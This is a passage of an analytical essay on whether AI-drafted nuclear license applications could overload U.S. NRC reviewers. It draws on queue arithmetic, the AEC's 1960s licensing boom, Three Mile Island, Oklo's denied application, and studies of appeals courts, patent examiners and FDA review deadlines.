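| Applications per year | Utilization | Total time, one team | Total time, eight teams |
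|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 3 months | 12 months |
| 6.4 | 80% | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 7.2 | 90% | 15 months | 23 months |
| 7.6 | 95% | 30 months | 37 months |
| 16 | 200% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

With eight teams, a 19 percent increase in applications, from 6.4 to 7.6 a year, more than doubles the average time. A regulator that comfortably met an 18-month limit would now miss it by a year and a half.

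These are averages for a simplified system. The NRC learns of many applications in advance through pre-application talks and can plan for them, which should shorten the queue. But its reviewers are not interchangeable. Perhaps only a handful can judge a condensate-return calculation, and if every applicant has a passive cooling system, those reviewers may be at 95 percent utilization while the agency as a whole is at 70 percent.

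### Why a deadline makes reviews thinner

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. According to the NRC's summary, the order requires the agency to streamline licensing, revise its regulations, and reorganize and reduce its staff. It also directs the NRC to finish approvals for new reactor designs within 18 months. This deadline is stricter than the ADVANCE Act's because it applies to the final decision, not just the staff's safety evaluation. Reuters reported that the deadline led critics to say the administration was weakening the agency's independence.

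The NRC has left the fixed deadlines to a future rule, but it has already changed its target schedules to match the order. The target for a license amendment, for example, is now 12 months instead of 24. Since October 2026 the NRC has also capped the fees it can charge for each review, which the order intended as a way to enforce the deadlines.

Too many applications cause delays if reviews have no deadline, and reduce the hours the agency can spend on each application if they do. A staff with H hours a year that must finish N applications a year can spend H ÷ N hours on each. If H is 480,000, that is 60,000 hours with eight applications and 30,000 with sixteen. For an application as long as NuScale's, the time per page falls from 5 hours to 2.5. Applicants complain about delays and members of Congress ask about them, but nobody outside the agency can easily see that a specialist spent two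 days on a heat exchanger calculation instead of four.

The fee caps could add to the pressure. An applicant pays for each hour of review until the fees reach the cap, and pays nothing for the hours after that. This weakens the incentive to file a short, clear application. The cap also gives NRC managers a reason to end an expensive review, even if good questions remain.

Thirty thousand hours might be enough. That is close to the NRC's own estimates for Clinch River and Long Mott, although those were for construction permits, which cover only a preliminary design. Much review time may also go into exchanges that matter little to safety. Dave analyzed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor reviews and classed 95 percent of the interactions as free of blocking issues. That finding is the basis for a proposal to let AI handle many of them. If review time were halved, the number of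 additional errors missed would depend on whether reviewers dropped the unimportant work first.

*Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025), a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, gives the best argument that deadlines are harmless. In 2024 the NRC planned to spend 27 months reviewing a construction permit application for Kemmerer, Wyoming, and it later cut this to 19. Much of the time saved came from the last stage, in which managers, lawyers and the advisory committee had reviewed the staff's work one after another, at times taking up a third of the schedule. The agency shortened this stage from nine months to four by running the reviews in parallel. At Clinch River, the staff finished early even on a tighter schedule.

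Finan is right that a shorter schedule need not mean less scrutiny, because an application gets no scrutiny while it sits unread for five months. But parallel review reduces waiting without giving specialists more hours. If an engineer needs 200 hours to check the cooling system in one application, two such applications need 400 hours, however the agency schedules the work. Finan's evidence therefore shows that the NRC can meet an 18-month deadline with its recent number of applications, but not that it could do so with twice as many.

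### New rules, less to review

The NRC is also trying to reduce the work each application requires. A new licensing framework for advanced reactors took effect in April 2026, and in May the agency proposed another for approving many microreactors quickly. The 553-page proposal that Patel describes followed in July. In September the NRC announced an overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, which Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* calls the agency's latest step to carry out the executive order.

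Rewriting regulations and guidance also takes staff time. Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the panels that fund the NRC, wrote to its chairman about this work (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They count 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They ask how many staff hours the rulemakings have used, and which licensing reviews or inspections the NRC has deferred or narrowed to make room. The answers would be a better guide to current capacity than total headcount is.

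The first major reactor rule that the agency completed under the order, in October 2026, covers designs that DOE or the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) has already authorized and tried out in its own demonstration reactors. An applicant for a commercial license can now rely on such an authorization, including its analyses and test data, to show that a design performs its safety functions. The NRC says in the rule that the main intent is to make reviews more efficient "and in turn increase capacity".

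The executive order says that the NRC should look only at new risks and not revisit those that the two departments have addressed, but the final rule still requires applicants to show how the earlier authorization meets NRC requirements and to deal with any changes in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that, after receiving 136 comments on its proposal, the agency also clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) reports that optional guidance issued in November maps some of the basic requirements for applicants.

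NRC staff can also get involved earlier. Camacho (2026), in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*, describes guidance that lets them observe the departments' reviews, ask questions and submit comments. Opponents of the order had worried that the NRC would not be able to double-check the departments' conclusions. A former NRC general counsel told Camacho that the guidance leaves the agency's own licensing process in place.

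Reusing a sound test is sensible, and this rule could save many hours without any loss of safety. However, it also suits AI drafting, because the new route calls for documents like Everstar's 208-page conversion of a DOE safety analysis. Suppose that DOE's reviewers had accepted the 90 percent condensate return in the earlier example because the demonstration reactor had a smooth containment wall. The tool would copy the figure accurately and cite an approved document, and an NRC reviewer with half the usual hours would have little reason to re-examine it. The safeguard is the applicant's account of what has changed, but someone has to realize that it should include the welds and brackets on the commercial reactor's wall.

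### Would the extra work come as new applications?

Writing is only part of the work of preparing a reactor application, so the assumption made so far, that faster drafting produces more applications, is doubtful. If writing takes up 20 percent of the effort (an invented figure) and AI makes it ten times faster, the total effort falls by 18 percent. The same engineers could then prepare about 22 percent more applications, which would be enough to raise a regulator's utilization from 80 percent to 98 percent.

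Even 22 percent may be too high, because developers also need capital, fuel, a site and test data. Fermi America filed the first part of its application in June 2025. A year later, the NRC was still waiting for the part with the site-specific information and had billed only $0.4 million of the $21 million it expected to charge. General Matter, which wants to enrich uranium for advanced and existing reactors, had told the NRC it intended to apply for licenses but had not yet done so. Finan blames applicants' business decisions for much of the delay in several license reviews of the 2010s, and a drafting tool would not have changed those decisions.

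Some delays come from a shortage of people to do the paperwork. According to its status report, the NRC postponed two reviews for the developer Terra Innovatum because the company was focusing its resources on other licensing activities. A small company in that position could use AI to keep several submissions going at once.

Existing plants are a more likely source of extra work. An owner who wants to amend a license already has the site, the fuel and decades of operating data, so the cost of preparing the request matters more. The NRC's backlog of amendment requests grew from 192 at the end of September 2025 to 310 nine months later. In that time, plants submitted 358 requests and the staff completed 244. Other requests from operating reactors rose from 39 in the summer of 2025 to 106 in the spring of 2026, including 29 for exemptions. Over the next four years, the agency expects an influx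 of applications to raise the power of existing reactors.

These figures give no evidence that AI caused the backlog. A 43-day government shutdown explains much of it, because completed reviews fell from 111 in one quarter to 41 in the next. If staff had kept up the earlier rate, the backlog would have been about 240. The NRC also still met most of its schedules, and in the spring it finished 93.5 percent of amendment reviews on time. But the backlog kept growing after the shutdown, and if AI makes amendments cheaper to request, it will do so when the NRC already has more requests than it can clear.

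Faster replies could shift work to the NRC in a similar way. In the spring of 2026, its staff sent 103 requests for additional information to companies with nuclear fuel facilities, and the companies answered 29. By the end of June, 161 requests were open. While an applicant is working on an answer, the reviewer can turn to another case. If AI produces the answers in days, reviewers will receive many of those 161 at about the same time. The speed helps applicants who already know the answer, but if a question was meant to send an engineer back to the laboratory, a fluent reply can arrive before that work is done.

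Documents may also get longer. Writers used to leave things out partly because each page took time to write, and AI removes most of that work. Applicants have some reason to include everything that might prevent a question, and the fee caps limit what they pay for the extra reading. If an application like NuScale's grew from 12,000 pages to 18,000 and the review stayed at 60,000 hours, reviewers would have 3.3 hours a page instead of 5. It would still count as one application in the NRC's quarterly figures.

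## What happened in earlier surges of nuclear license applications?

The largest surge of American reactor applications came in the late 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed it. The AEC received an average of 4.3 applications a year in fiscal years 1960 through 1965 and 18.3 a year over the next six years, according to a 1971 audit for Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO).

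The 2010 edition of *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker and Wellock, NRC; later edition 2024) attributes much of the 1960s boom in reactor sales to a sales tactic. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers. The manufacturers sold four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

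Reactors also grew in size faster than the industry gained experience operating them. Before Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger units. Most were between 800 and 1,100 megawatts, while operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Reviewers therefore faced harder questions on each application, as well as more applications.

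Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent, so each person had nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit took about a year to process in 1965 and more than 18 months in 1970. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

GAO found that applications to the AEC jumped in fiscal 1966 but that the agency's staff numbers did not rise significantly until the following year. By mid-1971 the two divisions that did most of the reviews had 171 percent more professionals than in 1967. Even so, the average time from a construction permit application to the report for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had doubled, from 7 months to 14.

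### Too busy to write the instructions

According to GAO, this happened because the AEC had assigned its new staff to individual cases and neglected the review process. The AEC had created a division in 1967 to write standards and guides, but by 1971 the division was spending only 20 percent of its time on them and much of the rest helping with applications. An official there thought the AEC needed 66 more safety guides.

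Because the requirements were vague, applicants left out information. An application filled four to six volumes, and reviewers took an average of 5.5 months to send their first set of questions. That first set could have as many as 177 questions, and staff estimated that 50 to 80 percent of them were requests for missing information. In the four cases GAO examined closely, applicants took about three months to answer. The AEC therefore did not have a complete application until about eight months after the review began, and the new material could force reviewers to reconsider what they had already read.

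This is probably the best historical argument for AI drafting. A tool that follows a template and lists the gaps, as Everstar's did in the DOE demonstration, could have prevented many of those questions and saved months. Better instructions alone might not have done so. The AEC's head of reactor licensing doubted that applicants would use them, because they were ignoring the guidance they already had. The AEC's guide told applicants to describe fencing and patrols at the site, yet reviewers still had to ask all four about them.

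Reviewers had little guidance. In 1969 the licensing division called a standard review plan a high priority, but only one person worked on it. In the eight months before November 1971, other duties left that person little time for the plan. When a branch chief proposed a handbook for reviewers, managers liked the idea and said he could compile it when he found the time. In two cases, the division put new employees in charge of an application within a month of hiring them.

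The audit also includes rare first-hand accounts of how workload and schedules affected the depth of reviews. Two of four project leaders told GAO that they had at times adjusted the depth of a review to suit the applicant's construction or operating dates, and the other two said they had not. The official in charge of site and radiological reviews said the group had accepted an applicant's analysis of an unproven piece of waste treatment equipment after discussing it with the applicant, because it lacked the staff for a thorough review. Reviewers also said they did very few of their own calculations to check an applicant's figures.

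The AEC replied that the official's concerns related to new limits on radioactive releases, and that it planned to add staff for these. It said its reviews had been "fully adequate" for the current requirements and that applicants made their statements under oath. An oath is a weak safeguard against honest mistakes. But GAO was auditing the AEC's management, not the engineering, so the interviews do not establish that any dangerous error got through.

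Reused evidence caused further trouble. Reactor manufacturers wrote "topical reports" on subjects such as fuel or cooling, which many applicants could cite. In August 1970 the licensing division had a list of 101 topical reports and had written up its conclusions on 22. One applicant cited 34 of the listed reports in its final safety analysis report. In its evaluation, the division discussed only three of these, and it had found all three inadequate in some respect. It used other evidence to make up for two. For the third, it decided that the reactor could run safely under the planned operating limits without the research results it had expected. Readers of an application could not tell from a citation whether anyone at the AEC had checked the report.

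The AEC accepted GAO's main recommendations. It published a standard format for safety analysis reports in 1972 and said it would stop accepting applications that were not reasonably complete. The standard review plan followed in 1975. The AEC had earlier tried to automate part of the work. It spent about $1.1 million on a computer system for reactor safety data and ended the project in June 1971, partly because it could not spare the staff. According to AEC officials, reviewers never used the data.

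A standard plan makes reviews more consistent and omissions easier to find, but it can also narrow what reviewers look for. The head of licensing saw this risk in 1970, when he told his managers to use checklists without restricting "the scope and innovation of inquiry".

### The dispute over emergency cooling

The hardest safety question of the boom came from the growth in reactor size. The AEC had assumed that the containment building, the final barrier, would hold even if the core melted. Larger cores produce more decay heat, and the manufacturers had not enlarged their containments in proportion. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the AEC to set up a task force, which reported in 1967 that a melted core could breach the containment. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks.

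There was little experimental evidence that emergency cooling systems worked. The AEC had planned to test them in a reactor in Idaho, but the project ran late, and the agency diverted money from it to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the emergency coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

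The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the methods that applicants and the AEC used to calculate what would happen in an accident. Reviewers would probably not have found this problem by spending more time reading applications, because the applications relied on the same methods.

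Reviewers knew that emergency cooling was uncertain. GAO traced one application from December 1966. AEC staff described the performance of the plant's cooling systems as "of continuing concern", but the AEC let the project proceed while the manufacturer did more research. In February 1971, with the plant close to its operating license, the staff judged that research inadequate. They accepted the system that July, after further calculations under new criteria.

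The AEC often postponed resolving safety questions. Its 1970 research plan listed 139 unanswered questions about water-cooled reactors and classed 44 of them as very urgent. A senior licensing official told GAO that the AEC's criteria were conservative enough to cover the unknowns, but he acknowledged that the staff had made no formal study to explain why plants could operate before the questions were answered.

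The AEC tried to settle the cooling issue quickly and quietly. According to the NRC history, utilities and Congress were pressing the agency to shorten its reviews, and at first it withheld the test results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Its interim criteria of June 1971 satisfied few critics. Public hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They led to small but important changes in the criteria. The dispute damaged trust in the AEC. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC.

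### What licensing missed at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. The much-disputed emergency cooling system started as designed, but the control room instruments did not make the leak clear to the operators, who cut the system's flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

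President Carter appointed the mathematician John Kemeny to chair the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which found that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. Some of the commission's most serious criticisms concerned what reviewers examined.

The relief valve is the clearest example. The NRC concentrated its reviews on equipment labeled "safety-related" and did not have to review equipment without that label. The relief valve lacked the label because a second valve, the block valve, could shut off the same line if the relief valve stuck. The block valve lacked it because the relief valve was in front of it. As a result, neither valve had to meet the NRC's design criteria. Each justification looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer had to read them together to see the problem.

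Applicants also had to analyze only accidents in which a single component failed. At Three Mile Island, several things went wrong together. According to the NRC history, the agency and the industry had assumed that a loss of coolant would most likely start with a break in a large pipe. They had spent much less effort on small failures that operators could make worse.

The NRC had received warnings. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended further study of various possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before Three Mile Island Unit 2 went into commercial operation. NRC staff classed the issue as "generic", meaning that it applied to many plants, which allowed them to license the reactor two years later without resolving it. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling during an incident, but an NRC publication listed the event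 as a valve malfunction. An inspector tried without success for about five months to raise the operators' action, and met two of the commissioners only a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

The NRC did not apply even the standard review plan to this reactor, because the plan did not cover plants that had received construction permits before September 1975. According to a senior NRC official, a requirement-by-requirement check would probably have led the agency to add a second kind of signal to seal the containment. Without that signal, the containment stayed unsealed for several hours, although the President's Commission found that this had little effect on the small releases.

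The NRC also hired the law firm of Mitchell Rogovin to run an independent inquiry. Its 1980 report found that the main problems were in management rather than equipment.

This evidence does not establish that a heavy workload caused the accident. A preoccupation with licensing could well have drawn attention away from operating experience, and generic issues were easier to postpone when plants were waiting for licenses. But a reviewer with twice the hours could still have passed over the relief valve under the same rules about what counted as "safety-related." The commission also thought these categories had encouraged companies to equate compliance with safety. That finding matters for AI drafting because a tool that reproduces the required categories very well will also reproduce their omissions.

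The NRC issued no operating licenses until February 1980 while it dealt with the Three Mile Island accident. It then tightened training requirements for operators, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, created an office to study operating experience and paid more attention to small failures. Over the next nine years it issued full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors.

### Did longer reviews make plants safer?

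*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022), a statistical study of American reactors, provides the most direct evidence. Among plants otherwise similar in age, technology and economic conditions, those with longer operating license reviews later reported fewer minor safety incidents. A review that took 10 percent longer was associated with about 4 percent fewer incidents per month.

Benson says the data do not establish cause and effect. For example, a cautious utility might answer questions slowly and also run its plant well. Review time also includes months of waiting in a queue. The study counts low-level incidents, which are frequent enough to analyze. Major accidents are too rare for this kind of comparison to link them to the length of a review.

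The causes of delay are also hard to separate, because the AEC faced many applications, larger designs, a new legal duty and growing public opposition at once. The legal duty came from a federal court ruling in July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to make its own environmental assessments. According to Benson, construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average. Applications already under review at the time of the ruling took 40 months, and later ones took 33.

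Some of the extra time probably went into real safety work. Benson summarizes a 1979 study by Cohen, who compared construction permit cases from the same year. Reviews with objections about preventing or containing accidents took 11.2 months longer, while procedural objections made no measurable difference. Cohen concluded that the main cause of delay was the staff's own uncertainty about reactor safety. Other problems also held up construction. *Nuclear regulation*, an article in the *Natural Resources Journal*, says that shortages at suppliers were as much of a bottleneck as licensing before 1972, and that utilities caused the delays after 1974.

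### The wave of 2007

After decades with almost no orders, American utilities filed 18 applications for combined licenses between 2007 and 2009, covering 28 reactors. The NRC had prepared by setting up a separate office for new reactors in 2006, hiring staff and encouraging applicants to standardize. For each reactor design, one utility filed a reference application, and the others copied as much of it as they could. Reviewers would settle a question once, on the reference application, then check that later applications matched its text and that nothing about their sites changed the answer.

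This was a sensible way to avoid the AEC's troubles, since five similar applications no longer needed five full reviews, but it depended on having a finished design to copy. Finan reports that the NRC first certified the AP1000 in January 2006, after about four years. Westinghouse then amended the design, partly to meet new requirements on aircraft impact, and the NRC did not certify the amended version until December 2011. The licenses for the two AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia took about three and a half years instead of the expected two to two and a half, and those for two more at V.C. Summer in South Carolina took about four. Finan attributes both delays largely to the changing design.

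Applicants who copy a design can also copy its unresolved questions, as the condensate return problem at Levy County shows. The NRC licensed the four AP1000s at Vogtle and Summer in early 2012, two years before its reviewers questioned Duke about the heat exchanger at Levy. All six reactors shared the basic design, so the issue was not unique to Levy. If Duke's application had been an exact copy, the policy of reviewing each issue once would have discouraged anyone from looking again.

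Standardization also lets engineers use one correction for a fault shared by every plant. AI drafting will make copying from a reference application faster and more accurate, which makes a thorough first review more valuable and any error in it more harmful.

Applicants suspended or withdrew ten of the 18 applications as natural gas became cheap and demand for electricity stagnated. The NRC eventually issued licenses for 14 reactors, but utilities completed only two, at Vogtle. The owners of the Summer project abandoned it in 2017, partway through construction. Much of the review work therefore went into plants that nobody built. A regulator that expects a surge from AI drafting could make the opposite mistake from the AEC's and hire for applications that never come, although the new staff could still help with the backlog at existing plants.

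### Oklo's missing information

In March 2020 the startup Oklo applied for a combined license for Aurora, a very small reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. It would produce 1.5 megawatts, according to POWER's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022). NRC staff found large gaps in the application during the acceptance review. They docketed it in June rather than sending it back, using a new two-step process in which they would spend about five months getting the missing information and then set a schedule for the full review.

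The NRC never completed the first step of its review of Oklo's application. The agency's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) describes two questions that Oklo had not resolved: how it had chosen the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that the plant had to withstand, and how it had decided which equipment was safety-related. Oklo asserted that the reactor needed no safety-related equipment to control the chain reaction, remove heat or retain radioactive material, but the staff could not see how the company had reached that conclusion.

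Both questions stem from Three Mile Island, where reviewers had considered too narrow a range of accidents and the labels had left out the relief valve. The NRC's insistence on answers suggests it had learned from the accident.

The NRC staff held public meetings, inspected Oklo's internal documents and sent formal questions. In December 2020 Oklo asked them to pause. In July 2021 it submitted two reports on its methods, which the staff called conceptual because another engineer could not have repeated the methods from the descriptions. The NRC listed eight areas that needed more information and held three more meetings. Oklo submitted revised reports in October, but the staff found no substantive new information in them. The agency denied the application on January 6, 2022, almost 22 months after Oklo filed it, and invited the company to apply again.

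The NRC denied the application before it had got far enough to judge whether the reactor was safe. Oklo told RadWaste Monitor that its application was the first of its kind that the agency had accepted for an advanced plant, so there were "many new things for all to learn". That is a fair point, and the NRC probably prolonged the process by docketing an incomplete application. Most of the trouble concerned two questions about a single tiny reactor, so a surge in applications does not explain the delay.

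AI drafting probably would not have helped Oklo. A tool could have turned the company's concept into longer reports with all the expected headings, but the staff wanted a method and the analysis behind it. The gap was easy to see because the reports were thin. Reviewers might have needed longer to establish that the method was missing from several hundred fluent pages.

### Back to the review times of 1971

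The NRC has recently completed several reviews much faster. It approved a second, more powerful NuScale design in May 2025, less than two years after docketing the application. In December 2025 the staff finished the safety evaluation for the Kemmerer construction permit, about 18 months after accepting the application. The table compares some of the planned schedules, as Finan reports them, with older reviews.

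| Review | Months to the safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| AEC construction permits, average for fiscal 1971 | 16 |
| AP1000, first design certification | 46 |
| Kemmerer construction permit, schedule set in 2024 | 27 |
| Kemmerer, revised schedule | 19 |
| Long Mott construction permit, schedule | 18.5 |
| Clinch River construction permit, schedule | just under 17 |

The new schedules are close to the times utilities complained about in 1971. The comparison with the AP1000 makes the improvement look larger than it is, because a certification, unlike a construction permit, covers a nearly complete design. Finan acknowledges this difference but had no other recent construction permits to compare.

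Some of the speed came from work regulators had already done. The Clinch River site had an early site permit, and the NRC could also use the Canadian regulator's analysis. NuScale's second design built on its first. In such cases, a shorter review can be just as thorough. A developer with a new type of reactor on a new site has much less to reuse.

The NRC is also losing staff, whereas the AEC expanded its reviewing divisions during its boom, though belatedly. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* reports that those who left in 2025 included the top staff official, the general counsel and many of the most senior technical experts. A new engineer may need years to learn which assumptions in a cooling calculation to question. Even the Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026), which proposes abolishing mandatory hearings and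 narrowing the advisory committee's role, calls for sufficient staff in key offices.

The finished reviews provide little evidence about safety yet, because none of these plants has operated. Completion dates also don't show how many hours each specialist spent or which questions the staff left for later. The NRC can issue a construction permit and leave many questions until the operating license.

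The President's Commission criticized this arrangement in 1979. It found that a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars by the time of the full safety review, which could make the regulator reluctant to order major changes. In the earlier example, the designer can move the brackets on a drawing if reviewers question the condensate return before construction, but the owner may have to alter a finished containment if they find the problem at the operating license stage.

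## Do overloaded reviewers miss more?

Overloaded reviewers probably do miss more, but nobody seems to have published a study that measures this for nuclear reviewers. Official reports on the NRC cover whether it has enough staff, not how many errors its reviewers catch. In June 2026, GAO named advanced reactor licensing as one of three areas that need prompt attention at the agency and said the NRC has had difficulty hiring and keeping staff for it. A 2023 recommendation on measuring recruitment and retention was still open when GAO last updated it. The NRC's Inspector General notes that even Executive Order 14300 acknowledges that reactor licensing may need more staff.

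The direct evidence therefore consists of two items from the history of licensing. In the 1971 audit of the Atomic Energy Commission, some reviewers said they had cut corners for lack of time, and Benson found fewer minor incidents at plants that had gone through longer reviews. Neither gives a detection rate, meaning the share of errors in an application that reviewers find. Calculating one requires knowing about the errors that reviewers missed, and those may stay hidden for decades. The best evidence on workload comes from other kinds of review.

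### Appeals courts flooded with immigration cases

Appeals judges, like safety reviewers, check other people's work for errors. In 2002, the US Attorney General set out to clear a backlog of some 56,000 deportation cases. The immigration appeals board sped up its decisions, and many of the people who lost took their cases to the federal appeals courts. About three-quarters of the cases came from the areas covered by two courts, the Second Circuit (which includes New York) and the Ninth Circuit (which includes California). The two courts' caseloads jumped by more than 40 percent.

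Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, used this surge as a natural experiment. Huang excluded the immigration cases and looked at civil appeals unrelated to the surge, such as contract and copyright disputes. The share of lower-court rulings that judges overturned in these appeals fell by about four percentage points in each court, from averages of roughly 10 percent in the Second Circuit and 13 percent in the Ninth. It stayed fairly flat in the nine circuits Huang used for comparison. If judges in the Second and Ninth Circuits had examined civil appeals as closely as before, their shares should have stayed about the same too.

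An earlier episode supports the same conclusion. By the spring of 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 seats were vacant. Reversals fell during the shortage and rose again after four new judges arrived later that year. Politics is an unlikely explanation, because the departures and the appointments both shifted the court toward judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

Litigants do not seem to have noticed either change, since they kept filing civil appeals at the usual rate. The courts' official standards of review had not changed, and a single decision to uphold a ruling looks the same whether the judges studied the case for a week or a day. A hurried specialist's safety evaluation would likewise look the same as an unhurried one.

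However, a reversal does not always correct a real error, and Huang suggests that judges who lack time may be right to defer to a trial court that knows the case better. It is also unclear from the study whether the change came from the judges, their clerks or the courts' staff attorneys.

The size of the extra workload is also disputed. Lavie (2016), in *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, studied the same surge with different statistical methods and found that the Second Circuit reversed less and took longer to decide, while judges in the Ninth Circuit dissented less. Jon Newman, a Second Circuit judge, objected in *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation* (Newman, 2017), which reports a hand count of the court's calendars. Filings rose by 66 percent between 2001 and 2005, but the number of cases that panels of judges considered rose by only 16 percent between the terms that began in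 2000 and 2004.

Newman also argues that reversing a ruling can take less work than affirming it, because one good argument is enough to reverse, whereas a court that affirms has to answer all of the loser's main claims. Lavie estimated the drop in the Second Circuit at only 1.3 percentage points, which Newman attributes to a slightly different mix of cases. Newman adds that Lavie did not identify any ruling that the court should have reversed but did not.

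These objections apply to Huang as well, though less strongly. A change in the mix of cases could plausibly explain a drop of 1.3 points, but it would have to be large to explain a drop of four points in two courts at once. The objection based on the 16 percent figure is harder to answer. If the judges' own work grew by only that much, much of the effect must have come through the staff, whose offices had filled up with case files.

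Reversal rates are also erratic. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* reports that the Second Circuit's rate rose from under 3 percent to over 11 percent in 2005, a change large enough to hide a small effect of workload. In a later analysis for the National Law Review, lawyers tentatively concluded that heavier caseloads had probably not affected the Sixth Circuit's decisions on the merits.

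The most recent study, Howell's *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (2026), tests the opposite change, in which courts gain judges. It covers more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts. Each added judge was associated with a 0.5 percentage point rise in the reversal rate, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.3, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. Only four of the courts had gained four or more judges at once. Howell also reproduced Huang's estimates with Huang's data but not with a second database, and attributes the failure to that database's quality. Overall, the court evidence leans toward an effect of workload but does not establish one.

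### Patent examiners with half the time

The evidence from patents is stronger, because it comes from following the same reviewers as their time per case shrinks. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets an examiner's hours per application according to the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by about 10 to 15 percent. The table shows the allotted hours for one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex.

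| Examiner's grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) tracked about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not be getting better inventions. Examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. At GS-14, they had about half as much time per application as at GS-7, and their grant rate was 10 to 19 percentage points higher, depending on how the analysis accounts for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68 percent.

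Frakes and Wasserman tested whether experienced examiners grant more patents simply because they recognize good inventions faster. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application and apply similar standards. The patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to have succeeded in both places than those granted at GS-7, so the extra patents were apparently weaker than the rest.

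Promotion also brings other changes, including more pay and, at the top two steps, less supervision. But grant rates also rose at the lower promotions, where the formal rules on supervision stay the same. When examiners stayed at one grade for several years, their grant rates eventually drifted down, even though their pay kept rising. This pattern is consistent with examiners slowly getting better at finding grounds for rejection, then having less time to look for them when they are promoted.

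Examiners made fewer rejections for obviousness, but rejections on other grounds did not decline. Obviousness rejections take the longest to prepare because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention was an easy step from what people already knew. The effect was modest, with obviousness falling by about five percentage points as a share of all rejections. The cooling tank example is a close parallel. The laboratory report on the smooth steel plate and the drawings of the containment wall, with its welds and brackets, are both free of mistakes. A reviewer can find the error only by putting the two together, which is the kind of checking the patent examiners cut back on.

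Other research on patents is more reassuring. A chapter of *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (Wilson-deGrazia, 2019), written with two colleagues, finds that learning explains most of the increase in how often senior examiners approve an application at the first step, without a loss of quality. But it also finds a difference in quality between junior examiners and those at pay grade GS-14. In *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, Matcham concludes from a model that the system screens applications fairly well, largely because examiners are well motivated. Motivated examiners can still run short of time, so this conclusion doesn't contradict the main result.

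In another chapter, Wilson-deGrazia shows that examiners narrow applications as well as approving or rejecting them. An examination with three formal actions instead of one adds about 30 words to the shortest main claim of a granted patent. Longer claims usually cover less, so applicants who face more rounds of questions end up claiming less. Safety reviewers' questions can narrow an applicant's claims in a similar way.

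### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The NRC's reviewers now face fixed deadlines as well as more work, and the best-known study of deadlines concerns medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency commits to target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before these dates. It then compared drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with those approved at other times.

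The odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved near the deadline, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

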